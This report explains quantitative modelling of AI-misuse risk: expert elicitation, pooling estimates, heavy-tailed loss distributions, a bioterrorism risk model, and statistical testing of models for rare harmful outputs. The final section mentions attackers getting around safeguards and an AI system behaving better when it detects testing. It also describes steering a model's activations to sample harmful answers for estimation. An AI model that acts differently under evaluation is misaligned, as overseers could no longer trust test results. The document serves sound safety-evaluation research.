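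Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that people exaggerate risks that come to mind easily and neglect those that don't. Experts know AI catastrophes only from descriptions, some of them vivid and much discussed. A panel of experts could therefore overestimate a famous scenario, such as an engineered pandemic, and underestimate an obscure one. Multiplying all the panel's answers by one correction factor would not fix both errors.

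### The IDEA protocol

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from experts. SaferAI used a version called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, explain in detail:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the questions and privately gives an estimate and a range for each.
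2. **Discuss.** The organisers show everyone's answers under code names. A facilitator then gets the experts to compare their evidence and to clear up different readings of the questions. They do not have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

When experts estimate a quantity, such as the number of attacks in a year, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They give the extremes first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. When experts estimate the probability of a single event, the organisers don't ask for their confidence, since many people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

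Having experts discuss their estimates can matter more than any formula for combining them. In an example from Hemming and colleagues, experts estimated the number of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the outlier's guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14.

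Hemming and colleagues designed the protocol for modest budgets, and experts can take part remotely. They recommend 10 to 20 participants and allow two to six weeks for up to 30 questions, plus two weeks to four months of preparation. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Its questions were more demanding. For a model of ransomware attacks on small firms, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, then repeat all 50 estimates after the discussion. The experts did this for only one of SaferAI's nine models. At up to a month per model, doing all nine could have taken the same group 81 person-months of part-time work.

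### Ranges that are too narrow

If an expert gives many 90% ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true value. Hemming and colleagues list overconfidence as a common problem in expert judgement, where fewer ranges contain the true value than the experts expect. Reviewers of the 1975 reactor study had similarly found that its error bounds were too narrow.

As in that study, ranges that are too narrow also lower the expected frequency. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges extend a factor of five either side of the median but contain the truth only half the time. With a lognormal distribution, the expected frequency is about 17 times the median, not the 1.6 times implied by taking the ranges at face value.

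SaferAI's team checked its own expert panel for signs of overconfidence. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range, so the team measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges tracked the distance from the group average. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports correlations from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. This is only indirect evidence of overconfidence, because the whole group could be wrong and an outlier right.

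Asking experts to state their own confidence is a partial remedy. Hemming and colleagues cite an experiment in which overconfidence fell when experts chose a confidence level themselves and the organisers then rescaled every range to the same level. But the usual rescaling rule works badly for small probabilities. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.1%, with a range of 0.01% to 1% and 60% confidence. To obtain a 90% range, the rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60:

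upper end = 0.1% + (1% − 0.1%) × 90/60 = 1.45%

The lower end falls below zero, so the organisers would set it to zero. This expert was clearly thinking in factors of ten, and a lognormal distribution with the same 60% range has a 90% range of about 0.001% to 9%. Its upper end is about six times the 1.45% given by the simple rule, so an analyst who put the 1.45% into a risk model would leave out much of the tail. Hemming and colleagues use the simple rule mainly to draw graphs for the discussion, and they invite experts to correct the results.

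### Asking about very small probabilities

The example suggests letting experts answer in powers of ten and doing any rescaling on that scale. Hemming and colleagues also recommend asking for frequencies where possible, such as "out of 10,000 attempts like this one, how many would succeed?" Comparisons with everyday risks only modestly reduced the effect of outrage on people's judgements in a study of radon and nuclear waste that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe. Analysts can also ask for the conditional probability of each step, which is usually large enough for people to have some feeling for it.

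Organisers also need to specify whether a "best guess" means the mean, the median or the mode (the single most likely value). The standard protocol doesn't, and the cyber study cites research showing that experts tend to give the mode. For a rare event, the three can differ widely. If an expert's beliefs follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 1,000 and a 90% range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the mode is about 1 in 7,100 and the mean about 1 in 375. Multiplying the damage by the mode rather than the mean would underestimate the expected loss 19-fold. SaferAI's team avoided this mistake by treating each best guess as a mode and fitting a distribution to it and the range.

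### Experts simulated by a language model

Human experts could cover only one risk model, so SaferAI's team used simulated experts for the other eight. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model from 2025, to answer as five people with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the cyber study, the team also ran the simulated experts on the small-firm ransomware model to compare them with the nine humans. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones. Such differences multiply, and in some comparisons the humans expected AI to increase risk by more than ten times as much as the simulated experts did.

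The simulated experts were also less uncertain than the humans. The humans' distributions of total risk had heavier tails when the hypothetical AI system was more capable, which makes sense because nobody has yet seen what such a system would do. The simulated experts' distributions didn't show this pattern and were more concentrated around their medians.

In two of the other models, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the simulated estimates implied that current AI reduces expected losses. The explanation generated by the language model was that AI tools would mislead skilled hackers or get in their way. The cyber study identifies a second cause. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and cutting off the upper end of a skewed range lowers its mean. Overconfidence therefore caused at least part of the apparent fall in risk.

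Nobody knows the true figures, so none of this proves that the humans were right. Murray and colleagues report that in an earlier test, the simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups. They also explain that the language model's answers expressed doubt about how much a system that had mastered a set of hacking puzzles would help in a real attack, and that doubt is reasonable. The simulated experts' narrow uncertainty is harder to defend, because five characters played by one language model share the same knowledge and blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

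Simulated experts are still useful to a team with little money. They can fill in a rough first version of every model, and human experts can then focus on the quantities and upper limits that affect the total most. Using simulated experts for the whole estimate is riskier, and SaferAI's team acknowledges that its totals may be systematically too low.

### How pooling changes the answer

Suppose nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The organisers can take the median, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) or the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together). The results differ by up to a factor of 11. The last column shows the results if three of the nine change their answer to 10%.

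| Pooling rule | Nine say 0.1%, one says 10% | Six say 0.1%, four say 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.16% | 0.63% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.09% | 4.06% |

The median protects the estimate from mistakes. Hemming and colleagues warn that experts often mix up percentages and proportions. If ten experts all mean 0.1%, but one types 0.1 where the form expects a proportion, that expert has entered 10%. The arithmetic mean rises from 0.1% to 1.09%, while the median stays at 0.1%. But the median also doesn't reflect real disagreement, since it would stay at 0.1% even if four of the ten thought the risk was a hundred times higher.

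The geometric mean makes sense if all the experts are estimating the same thing from similar evidence and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Answers of 0.01% and 1% have a geometric mean of 0.1%, whereas their arithmetic mean is about 0.5%. But if even one expert answers zero, the pooled estimate is zero.

The arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability if each expert is equally likely to be right. If nine experts put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.09%. The arithmetic mean also suits experts who have seen different cases. Suppose 1 attack in 1,000 gets past a defence, and ten experts have each seen 100 different attacks. Together they will have seen one success on average. If they have seen exactly one and each reports the success rate they saw, nine will say 0% and one will say 1%. The arithmetic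 mean is then 0.1%, which is correct, while the median and the geometric mean are both zero.

The arithmetic mean is therefore usually the best choice for calculating an expected loss, provided the organisers have first checked the outliers for errors. The starfish example shows how badly it can fail without that check. The organisers should also publish the individual answers, as Hemming and colleagues advise. If the choice of averaging rule would change the decision, then the decision depends on whether the one dissenting expert is right, and the organisers should spend any remaining time examining that expert's reasons.

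Pooling the ranges raises a similar problem. Most users of IDEA average the experts' lower ends and upper ends separately. Hemming and colleagues defend this as quick and easy to understand, but they cite two large comparisons, one of them covering 73 elicitation studies, in which it performed poorly compared with combining the experts' full distributions. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0.01% to 0.1% and another's is 1% to 10%. Averaging the ends gives about 0.5% to 5%, which excludes the first expert's entire range and the upper half of the second's. If both distributions are lognormal, an equally weighted mixture of them has a 90% range of about 0.01% to 8%. SaferAI's team used a mixture for their human experts.

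### Forecasters and specialists on existential risk

Organisers could give more weight to experts with a good record. Hemming and colleagues consider past performance on similar questions the best guide to who will do well, and a better one than seniority. But for catastrophes there are no similar questions with known answers, and people with good records on other questions disagree with the specialists.

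*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the largest comparison, which began in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. The tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. The superforecasters gave much lower probabilities of catastrophe than the experts.

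A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the tournament, brought together 22 people to examine the disagreement about AI more closely. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute chose people who disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than between typical specialists and superforecasters. Weighting the two groups equally gives an arithmetic mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of about 1.5%, so the choice of pooling rule alone changes the combined estimate more than sixfold.

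The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions with known answers by mid-2025. That result removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, but it does not support the experts' high figures.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so most. Language models scored much higher than forecast on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. People who expected a low risk partly because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimate of the risk. But the tests measure capability, and the two groups could agree about that and still disagree about whether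 capable systems would cause a catastrophe.

Since a few years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence for either side, the 22 participants looked for questions that will be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. A team building a risk model could ask its own experts to do the same whenever their estimates are far apart.

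## Modelling the size of the damage

A risk model can go furthest wrong in its estimate of damage, because one incident can do a million times as much damage as another, while a probability cannot exceed 1. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* identifies damage per attack as a factor that probably has a heavy (or "fat") tail.

### What fifty past events can show

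The standard formula for a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest possible loss is 1, the chance that a loss is greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, losses ten times as large are about 16 times as rare, and the average loss is α/(α − 1) = 6.

The worst 1% of events are those with losses above 0.01^(−1/α), which is 46. Above any threshold, the average Pareto loss is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so these events average about 279. For the worst fraction p of events, the share of the expected loss is

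share = p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α)

With p = 0.01 and α = 1.2, the worst 1% of events cause 0.01^(1/6), or 46%, of the expected damage. But a record of 50 independent events has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of including none of these events.

The 60% of records without such an event average a loss of about 3.2, just over half the true figure. The other 40% average about 10.2. As in the four-class example, most records give too low an estimate even though the average across all records is right.

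The choice of formula matters as much as the data. Carpenter and colleagues give the exponential distribution as the simplest case for modelling the size of harm from AI. It has a thin tail, so an analyst who used it would conclude that the worst 1% of events hardly matter.

| Distribution of losses | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10% |
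| Pareto, α = 1.5 | 22% |
| Pareto, α = 1.2 | 46% |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 66% |

An analyst can estimate α from ordinary losses and extrapolate to larger ones, but fifty events give only a rough estimate. The standard error is about α/√50, or 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.53. The average loss is 2.9 if α is 1.53 and infinite if α is 1 or below.

Extrapolation also assumes that severe events follow the same pattern as mild ones. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared predicted and observed numbers of severe errors for 21 language models with downloadable weights. For 17 of the models, the prediction was too low by more than a factor of 1.5, and no prediction was too high. Errors in a model's answers are not catastrophes, but they are common enough to test the method.

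### Multiplying most likely values

When there is no record of losses, modellers often estimate the damage by multiplying several factors, such as the number of firms hit, the days each is offline and the cost per day. Suppose there are five independent factors, each lognormally distributed, and the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1. The 90% range for each factor then runs from about one fifth of its median to five times its median.

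The mean of each factor is e^0.5, or 1.65, times its median. For the product of all five, the ratio is

(e^0.5)⁵ = e^2.5 ≈ 12

An analyst who multiplies the five medians therefore gets a twelfth of the expected damage. Multiplying the five modes, or most likely values, gives a far lower estimate, about 1/1,800 of the expected damage, because each factor's mode is only 37% of its median.

To fix this error, the analyst only has to ask for each factor's mean or calculate it from the factor's range, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means.

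Multiplying factors together also creates a heavy tail, even when each factor looks harmless on its own. The worst 1% of outcomes in this example account for 46% of the expected loss, which happens to match the Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. But the worst 1 in 10,000 account for 22% of the expected loss under the Pareto distribution and only 7% under the lognormal. Few records are long enough for an analyst to determine which distribution applies.

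### SaferAI's bounded distributions

Murray and colleagues draw each factor from a distribution instead of multiplying single values. For probabilities they use the beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For quantities such as damage they use a stretched version called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m, a highest value b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. They note that lognormal or gamma distributions could suit costs, but they prefer to use one family throughout and like that bounded curves rule out impossible values.

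A PERT curve ends soon after the values an expert considers plausible. For a quantity that cannot be negative, the curve ends at no more than about 2.2 times its 95th percentile. If an expert puts the 95th percentile for average damage at $10 million, no run of the simulation can use a figure above about $22 million.

The upper limit of a PERT curve does not greatly lower the expected loss unless the expert is extremely unsure. A PERT curve with its minimum and mode at zero has a mean equal to 37% of its 95th percentile. For a lognormal whose 90% range extends a factor of five either side of the median, the mean is 32% of the 95th percentile. This rises to 65% if the range extends a factor of about 140 either side.

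A more serious problem is that the curves cover only uncertainty about the average attack. SaferAI instructs its simulated experts to give a range "not reflecting variance within a population". Murray and colleagues therefore expect to underestimate the total risk when tails are fat, and want tail risks modelled separately.

The expected loss would still be right if experts knew the true average, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that people find the likelihood and size of extreme events hard to judge by intuition. An expert who estimated the average from 50 incidents, drawn from a distribution with α = 1.2, would probably have seen none of the worst 1% of incidents, so even the expected loss can be too low.

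### Giving the tail its own distribution

Perrier shows one way to model the tail separately. With probability 1 − ε, a loss comes from an ordinary distribution, which the analyst can fit to data from a similar process without AI. With a small probability ε, it comes from a heavy-tailed one:

F(x) = (1 − ε) F_ordinary(x) + ε F_tail(x)

For the tail, Perrier suggests the generalised Pareto distribution. The reason comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values. For a wide class of distributions, losses above a high enough threshold u approximately follow

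P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is negative, the losses have a maximum. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. When ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a Pareto distribution with α = 1/ξ, so α = 1.2 corresponds to ξ = 0.83. The average is infinite if ξ is 1 or more.

To use the theory, an analyst picks a threshold, fits ξ and β to the losses above it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities by the share of events that exceed the threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to plot the average excess over each possible threshold and look for the point where the plot becomes a rising straight line.

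Suppose an ordinary attack costs $500,000 on average, and 1 attack in 1,000 falls in a tail that starts at u = $50 million. With a shape parameter ξ of 0.8 and a scale parameter β of $40 million, the average loss in the tail is u + β/(1 − ξ), or $250 million. This raises the average across all attacks to $750,000. With ξ = 0.9 and β = $45 million, the tail average is $500 million and the overall average is $1 million. A small change in ξ can therefore affect the estimate more than better data on ordinary attacks would.

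*Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing* (2026) warns that the fitted formula may not match the true tail. AI modellers also lack loss data to fit it to. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance methods to AI services, finds a similar lack of data on how strongly extreme losses are linked, and proposes using cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases as substitutes. Perrier proposes that specialists choose ε and ξ by judgement, then revise them as incidents accumulate.

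### Losses with a physical maximum

A fitted tail that implies an infinite average death toll must be wrong, because no event can kill more people than are alive. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) showed how to use data that produce such a fit. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million, and the raw data looked like a sample from a distribution with an infinite mean.

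To deal with this, they transformed each death toll Y using the smallest toll L and the largest possible toll H, which they set at the world population of 7.7 billion:

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes ordinary values, turning a toll of 150 million into about 152 million. But as Y approaches the whole population, φ(Y) goes to infinity, so the transformed values have no maximum and extreme value theory applies to them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls above 200,000, then reversed the transformation to get an average consistent with the limit. They call this the shadow mean because it is not visible in the data.

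For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean was 20.1 million deaths, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million. For all 72 epidemics, the shadow mean was about 7 million and the observed average was 4.9 million. The same approach gave a larger correction for war deaths. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports a shadow mean almost three times the sample mean at low thresholds.

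Only about 25 epidemics exceeded the threshold, so the estimate of ξ, 1.62, has a standard error of 0.52. The 95% interval includes values as low as 0.6, for which the average would be finite even without a limit. To test whether unreliable death tolls could explain the result, Cirillo and Taleb randomly changed every toll by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and ξ stayed above 1. But this test does not show whether ancient plagues and modern influenza belong in one distribution. Medicine has made some epidemics less deadly, and air travel helps others spread.

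A simpler approach is to cut off the distribution at the limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, prefer their transformation because it is smooth, which lets them use extreme value theory. The cut-off still shows how much the limit matters. If deaths follow a Pareto distribution that starts at 10,000 with α = 0.8, and tolls above the limit are counted as equal to it, the average is about 275,000 deaths with a limit of 100 million and 720,000 with a limit of 8 billion. The analyst should therefore base the limit on the size of the population or economy at risk, because the worst event on record, or the top of an expert's range, will usually be too low.

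The online essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a fire insurer with monthly revenue of $2.5 million and claims of around $N million every N^1.5 months, and concludes that its expected profit is minus infinity. Commenters replied that insurance policies have limits, so claims do too. The conclusion also depends on how one reads the claims schedule. If it gives the frequency of claims of $N million or more, then α is 1.5 and expected claims are $3 million a month, which is finite but would still ruin the insurer.

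This objection doesn't affect the essay's other point. If the insurer prevents the fires that happen every year or every decade, it removes most of the warnings without reducing the largest losses. It would also have less data for estimating the tail.

### Weitzman's argument and its critics

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could undermine ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they are unsure even of the spread of the distribution they are estimating. Averaging over the possible spreads turns a normal distribution into a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails.

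Ignoring uncertainty about a distribution's spread can greatly understate the chance of extreme values. Suppose an analyst has ten observations from a normal distribution and knows its mean but not its standard deviation. If the analyst treats the estimated standard deviation as exact, the calculated chance that the next value is more than five estimated standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. A standard Bayesian calculation that allows for error in the estimate gives about 1 in 3,700.

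Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as people approach destitution. In the model, that value rises exponentially as the climate outcome worsens, while the probability of the outcome falls only as a power law. The expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite, and society should apparently give up almost everything today to secure it. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. He concluded that the results of a cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on how the analyst limits the worst losses, and he did not recommend making such a sacrifice.

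William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that society would pay any amount to avoid even a tiny chance of consumption falling to zero. Robert Pindyck added that if the value of an extra unit of consumption has a ceiling, willingness to pay is finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a heavy-tailed one. The theorem also gives no way to divide a budget among pandemics, nuclear war and climate change if they all have infinite expected losses.

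These objections defeat the infinite result but not the first half of the argument. Most AI risk models count deaths or dollars, so they do not rely on Weitzman's assumption about destitution. But they are based on very little data, and a modeller who treats an estimated spread as exact will underestimate the probability of extreme losses.

### Simulating outcomes as well as beliefs

Once a model has a distribution of damage, a two-level simulation can combine it with uncertainty about the inputs:

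1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one possible set of facts from the experts' beliefs, such as an attack rate and a value of ξ.
2. In the inner loop, it treats those facts as true and simulates many years, drawing a random number of attacks and a separate loss for each.
3. It repeats both loops many times and counts how often the annual loss exceeds each amount.

Suppose experts think the annual chance of a $10 billion attack is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. Simulating only the outer loop gives an expected loss of either $100 million or $300 million, so it never produces a figure above $1 billion. The two-level simulation gives the same average of $200 million but also shows a 2% chance of losing $10 billion in a year. Murray and colleagues left this method out to keep their first version simple, but they list it as a possible extension.

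The inner loop can also include common causes. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models losses from AI agents when an adversary triggers 3% of episodes and makes several risk factors worse at once. Multiplying the average of each factor gives an expected loss of $838 per episode, but the correct figure is $1,775. One episode in 1,000 loses more than $373,084, and adversaries trigger 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but an analyst who looked only at the average loss would miss the adversaries' role in the worst episodes.

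### Drawing rare cases on purpose

An ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on common events. This hardly matters for a simple model that a laptop can run a million times. But *Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Catastrophe Insurance Tail-Risk Pricing* notes that a detailed catastrophe model can take minutes to hours per scenario. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing rare cases more often than they occur, then giving each a smaller weight to compensate:

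weight = true probability of the case / probability of drawing it

Suppose 999 attacks in 1,000 cause a loss of 1 or 2, with equal chances, and the remaining one causes a loss of 500 or 1,500, also with equal chances. The true average is 2.50. An analyst who can afford only ten runs decides to draw the catastrophic kind half the time. Each catastrophic draw then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each ordinary draw a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. One possible set of ten draws is:

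| Kind of attack | Losses drawn | Total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 1.998 | 12.0 |
| Catastrophic | 500, 1,500, 1,500, 500, 1,500 | 5,500 | 0.002 | 11.0 |

Dividing the weighted total of 23.0 by ten gives an estimate of 2.30, which is 8% too low. With ten ordinary runs, the analyst would have had a 99% chance of seeing no catastrophe and estimating about 1.5. In the other 1% of cases, the estimate would have been above 50. An ordinary simulation would need about 1,000 times as many runs to match the precision of importance sampling here.

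The method removes only the error from running too few simulations. It cannot correct a wrong probability of catastrophe, or sample catastrophic cases that the model doesn't include.

### Deaths in a bioterrorism model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, shows how strongly these choices can affect a published estimate. Righetti considers individuals or very small groups who might build a virus and cause an epidemic, and multiplies six quantities: the number of people with the means, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could overcome practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, and the number of deaths if it does.

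Righetti then supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and Righetti values the increase at roughly $100 billion.

These "expected" deaths appear to be medians of the simulation results. Righetti describes the baseline of 2,000 as the median, and the figures do not match the report's average severity of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. Multiplying that average by the 1.05% annual chance of an epidemic gives about 26,000 expected deaths a year. The same calculation for the baseline gives about 4,000, so the increase would be about 22,500. Even this may be too low, because the probabilities are also near the middle of very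 skewed ranges. If the simulated deaths are roughly lognormal, the report's 90% ranges imply means of about 8,000 and 58,000. The increase in expected deaths would then be about 50,000 a year, four times the headline figure.

The assumed severity matters even more. Righetti compared forecasts and several sources on past epidemics. Excluding a study of influenza pandemics, most averages were between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and much of this came from a small chance of epidemics that kill over 100 million people. Without those epidemics, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The table applies these figures to the same 0.9 percentage point increase in probability.

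| Average deaths per epidemic | Source of the figure | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | Lowest average without epidemics above 100 million deaths | 3,600 |
| 1.1 million | Highest average without them | 9,900 |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's estimate | 22,500 |
| 4.5 million | Highest average with them | 40,500 |
| 20 million | Study of 20th-century influenza pandemics | 180,000 |

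The highest result is 50 times the lowest, although the chance of an attack is the same throughout. Righetti similarly models a more severe scenario in which AI also helps to discover new viruses. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but estimated deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 because Righetti assumes a deadlier virus.

One argument for the lower figures is that forecasters, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics with over 100 million deaths were much less likely than the historical record implies. Righetti suggests that a virus that deadly may be far harder to design deliberately. Someone who accepts this should lower the probability of the extreme cases but still include them, because even a small chance of 100 million deaths adds a lot to the average.

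Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Righetti told them to pay attention to the tails and let them set a maximum for any distribution. Their median estimate was an increase from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000, with a 90% range of 550 to 250,000 for the higher figure. The ranges widened through the model, from about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people to two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths.

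Individual reviewers disagreed more than the medians suggest, and for some quantities their 90% ranges did not overlap. They had also read Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own, and Righetti acknowledges that this could have anchored them. The similar medians are therefore weak evidence that the estimate is right.

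## Testing an AI system for rare failures with a limited number of tests

Some inputs to a risk model describe the AI system itself, such as how often it gives a dangerous answer or how well it writes malware. Testers can measure these instead of asking experts to guess. But they can run only a tiny fraction of the queries the system will receive after deployment, so a failure that never appears in testing can still happen many times a day.

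### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of queries. The chance that testers see no failures in n independent tests is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

After a clean record, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Ten thousand clean tests leave an upper limit of 0.03%, and at a billion queries a day, that is up to 300,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, testers would need 3 billion clean tests, or as many queries as users send in three days.

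The upper limit is usually a poor best estimate, because the true rate may be far lower. But entering zero is worse, because it implies that the failure is impossible and gives any scenario that requires the failure a probability of zero.

Bayes' theorem gives a figure in between. Suppose that before testing, an analyst thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be any power of ten from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the analyst's expected failure rate is about 1 in 91,000, or 11,000 failures a day. An analyst who began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would get about 1 in 10,000, or 100,000 failures a day. The starting assumption matters this much because a system would probably pass all 10,000 tests whether its failure rate was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million.

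### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the queries the system will receive. Testers often break this assumption by generating many tests from a few templates. If 10,000 tests come from 100 templates and the system always reacts to a template in the same way, they amount to only 100 tests, so the limit is 3%.

Attackers are a bigger problem. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 comes from someone trying to get around the safeguards, and a tenth of these attempts succeed. At a billion queries a day, that makes 10,000 failures daily, but a test set of ordinary queries would show none of them, however large it was. A capable system might also behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

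Testers also have to recognise failures. If the person or program judging the answers misses half the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Unrepresentative tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Many safety tests consist entirely of hostile queries, and the failure rate on those is far above the rate in ordinary use. An analyst who knows what share of real queries are hostile can correct for this by multiplying the measured rate by that share.

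### Asking the same question thousands of times

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model might refuse a request 9,999 times and comply once. Most safety tests make each request only once or a few times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models with downloadable weights, without trying to get around the safeguards, and had another model judge the answers. In the single-try test, each model picked the most likely word at every step.

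| Model | Harmful answer on a single try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% of requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could account for part of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would make 63% of requests look unsafe over 10,000 tries, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. Unless it makes more mistakes on Llama-3.1-8B's answers than on Olmo-3-7B's, false alarms can't explain most of the 74% of requests flagged for Llama-3.1-8B.

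Making every request 10,000 times is expensive. To reduce the cost, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling:

1. They made an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compared the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on harmful and harmless examples, then added the average difference to its activations as it wrote.
2. They kept the unsafe version close to the original by blending the two models' predictions, or by switching back to the original after the first part of an answer.
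3. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original was to write it, compared with the unsafe version.

If q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version writes answer x, p(x) is the probability that the original does, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and the original model was 500 times less likely to write each of them. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities of about this size with 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Overall, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts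 in two of the models, and saved the most effort where the behaviour was rarest.

The comparison is less informative about the rarest failures because Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, since they had nothing to compare the estimates with. If the original model can be harmful in a way that the unsafe version seldom is, most importance sampling estimates will be too low, even though their average over many repetitions would be right. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems seldom have. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering, so it is unclear how well the method works for AI agents on long tasks.

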